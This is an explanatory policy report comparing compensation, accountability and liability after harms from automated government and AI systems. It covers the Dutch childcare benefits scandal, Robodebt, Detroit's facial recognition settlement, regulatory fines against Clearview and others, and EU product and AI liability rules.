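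The Dutch government combined the two methods, paying €30,000 first and promising more to anyone who could show a higher loss. This is sensible as long as few people need the second stage, which was meant for exceptions. But by June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had claimed additional damages, and the government expects about 26,000 to do so, well over half of all recognised victims. The government also kept adding better ways to claim, and the ministry admits that some parents delayed claiming because they hoped for a better option.

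A flat payment should come first, because people with debts need money soon. Before the second stage opens, the authority needs to settle the rules, have enough staff and publish an estimate of how many people will use it. If the authority lost the records or never kept them, it is fair to believe the claimant. The authority should still search for the records before making the first payment, because using them against people afterwards would be wrong.

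### Robodebt: refunds and two settlements

Australia's task was easier in one respect, because the government could use its own system to identify the debts Robodebt had calculated by averaging annual income. From 2020 it refunded the money it had collected on those debts and cancelled the unpaid balances. The man in the earlier example would have got his A$5,850 back.

The first class action settlement, which the Federal Court approved in 2021, added A$112 million. The government had collected money from about 381,000 people, so this came to less than A$300 each, roughly the interest they might have earned. It included nothing extra for missed rent payments or the fear of debt collectors.

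The royal commission then uncovered how much officials had known about the scheme's illegality, and lawyers reopened the case. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved a second settlement. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. The settlement totals A$548.5 million, including up to A$13.5 million in legal costs.

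SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the unlawful debts (A$1.76 billion) and the two settlements. Nearly three quarters of the total is therefore money that people never owed.

Recipients of compensation can lose other benefits if the welfare agency counts it as income. Under the simplified rule in the earlier example, a payment of A$3,800 would cancel a fortnight's benefit of A$500. In September 2026 the Australian government announced a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports. It planned to introduce the law in parliament and to make the payments before the end of 2026. Dutch victims have a similar exemption at home, but those who have moved abroad may lose benefits there, because the Dutch government considers it unrealistic to negotiate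 exemptions with other countries.

| | Dutch recovery operation | Robodebt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People compensated | About 44,000 | About 125,000 in the second settlement |
| Average payment | €40,400, before additional damages | A$3,800, on top of refunds and the first settlement |
| Who set the terms | Government and parliament | The parties, with a court's approval |
| Cost | €6.9 billion by the end of 2025 | More than A$2.4 billion, mostly refunded or cancelled debts |

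The Dutch scheme paid far more per person than the Australian settlement, partly because a typical family had lost more. The Australian settlement, however, has a fixed total and an end date. An Australian whose false debt led to bankruptcy may have good reason to prefer the Dutch approach, but some Dutch parents have waited six years under it and may prefer a settlement like Australia's.

### Who was held personally responsible

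Few individuals have faced consequences in either country. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and Mark Rutte also led the next government. Dutch prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

In Australia, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two officials but referred nobody for prosecution. The Australian Public Service Commission had earlier found that 12 current and former officials, including two heads of department, broke the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It could fine or demote those still in the public service but could not punish those who had left. Such rules do little to deter officials who expect to leave before an inquiry reports. If officials routinely had to sign off, by name, on a system's legality before launch, they would at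 least find it harder to say afterwards that somebody else was responsible.

### A settlement that changed police practice: Detroit

Robert Williams's settlement with Detroit compensated him and also protected others from the same harm, which money alone does not do. Facial recognition software had matched a blurred security camera image of a shop thief to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Police put the photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and she picked him. In January 2020 they arrested him on suspicion of stealing watches, outside his home and in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

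The line-up added almost no evidence for the match, although it seemed to confirm it. The software searches a large database for the faces most similar to the one in the image. If the thief is not in the database, the software still returns people who look like the thief, and a witness shown one of them among six photographs will naturally pick that person.

Under the settlement of June 2024, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and changed its rules:

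- Officers may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result.
- They may not arrest anyone on the strength of a line-up that directly follows such a result, unless they have independent evidence.
- They receive training on the technology's errors, including its higher rate of mistakes with people of colour.
- The department audits every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

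A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The second rule is the most valuable, because many police forces already forbid arrests based on a match alone, and officers can easily get around that ban by using a line-up.

The settlement binds only Detroit, and wrongful arrests have continued elsewhere. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after facial recognition software suggested him and the victim picked his photograph out of a line-up. The New York Times reported that he was eight inches taller and about 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. Detroit's rule would have required independent evidence, and Williams's phone location data suggested he was elsewhere. In the same year, Angela Lipps from Tennessee spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition in a bank fraud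 case. Her bank records indicated that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

### What fines can and cannot do

A fine can make breaking the law expensive, but the people harmed do not receive the money. In the Netherlands, one part of the state paid another when the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million in 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

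Appeals delay payment further. Dutch law suspends a data protection fine while the company contests it, so Uber does not yet have to pay its €825 million fine. An order to stop the practice can help people sooner, and a regulator's findings may save them work if they sue. Under the GDPR, they can claim compensation for financial and other damage. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person must have suffered actual damage in addition to a breach of the rules, though the damage need not be serious.

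Regulators can struggle to enforce fines against a company that has no assets or staff within their reach. One example is Clearview AI, which sells police forces a tool that searches its billions of internet photographs. Between 2022 and 2024, the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch regulators fined it a total of €90.5 million. France later added €5.2 million for non-compliance, but Pi and colleagues noted that the company still has not complied. The Dutch authority has considered whether it can hold the company's directors personally liable, which might work better because it could act against them when they travel to its jurisdiction.

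Americans whose photos Clearview collected without asking could sue the company, but it did not have enough money to compensate them all. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gives them a 23 per cent stake in Clearview. The stake was then worth about $52 million, and they will receive more if the company does well.

### Liability law: who has to pay

Under ordinary civil law, a victim who wants compensation from a company usually has to prove that somebody was at fault, that she suffered damage and that the fault caused it. Each is difficult to prove when a model has thousands of variables and the provider keeps it secret.

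In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. It would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed a causal link between the two unless the company disproved it. Industry groups argued that the proposal added complexity to a field that already had enough new rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

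The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not careless, and a court can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's European representative.

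The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, which are the usual harms in decisions about rights.

| Harm | Covered by the new directive? |
| --- | --- |
| A faulty diagnostic tool misses a tumour and the patient's health suffers | Yes |
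| A wrong fraud score costs a claimant three months' rent | No |
| The same claimant develops a depression that a doctor diagnoses | Possibly, if she can link it to a defect in the software |
| A hiring tool rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity | No |

The rent claimant and the job applicant have to rely on national law, the GDPR or equality law. A claim for a few thousand euros is rarely worth an individual lawsuit, so collective actions matter. The legal costs of the second Robodebt settlement came to at most A$108 for each of the 125,000 claimants, far less than any of them would have paid to hire a lawyer individually. Since 2023, EU countries have had to let approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers for breaches of certain laws, including the GDPR. National law determines whether people can bring a collective claim against a benefits agency. The Netherlands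 allows it, but many countries are more restrictive.

Other proposals would make providers bear more of the cost. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with one party that the victim can always turn to first. That party would compensate the victim and then recover the money from whoever caused the fault. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants duties for everyone in the supply chain.

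Providers reply that they do not control how a customer uses their product. A council may set the threshold too low or ignore the instructions, and holding providers strictly liable for such choices would raise prices for careful customers too. This is a fair objection to making providers liable for everything, but it is weaker for faults in the model itself, which the provider can test for and a single council often cannot.

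Until the law changes, the contract between a public body and its AI provider determines how they split the cost of compensation. Suppose a council's scoring tool wrongly refuses 1,000 people and each is owed £2,000. If the contract caps the provider's liability at £100,000, the council has to pay the other £1.9 million from its services budget, and the provider has little financial reason to look for further faults.
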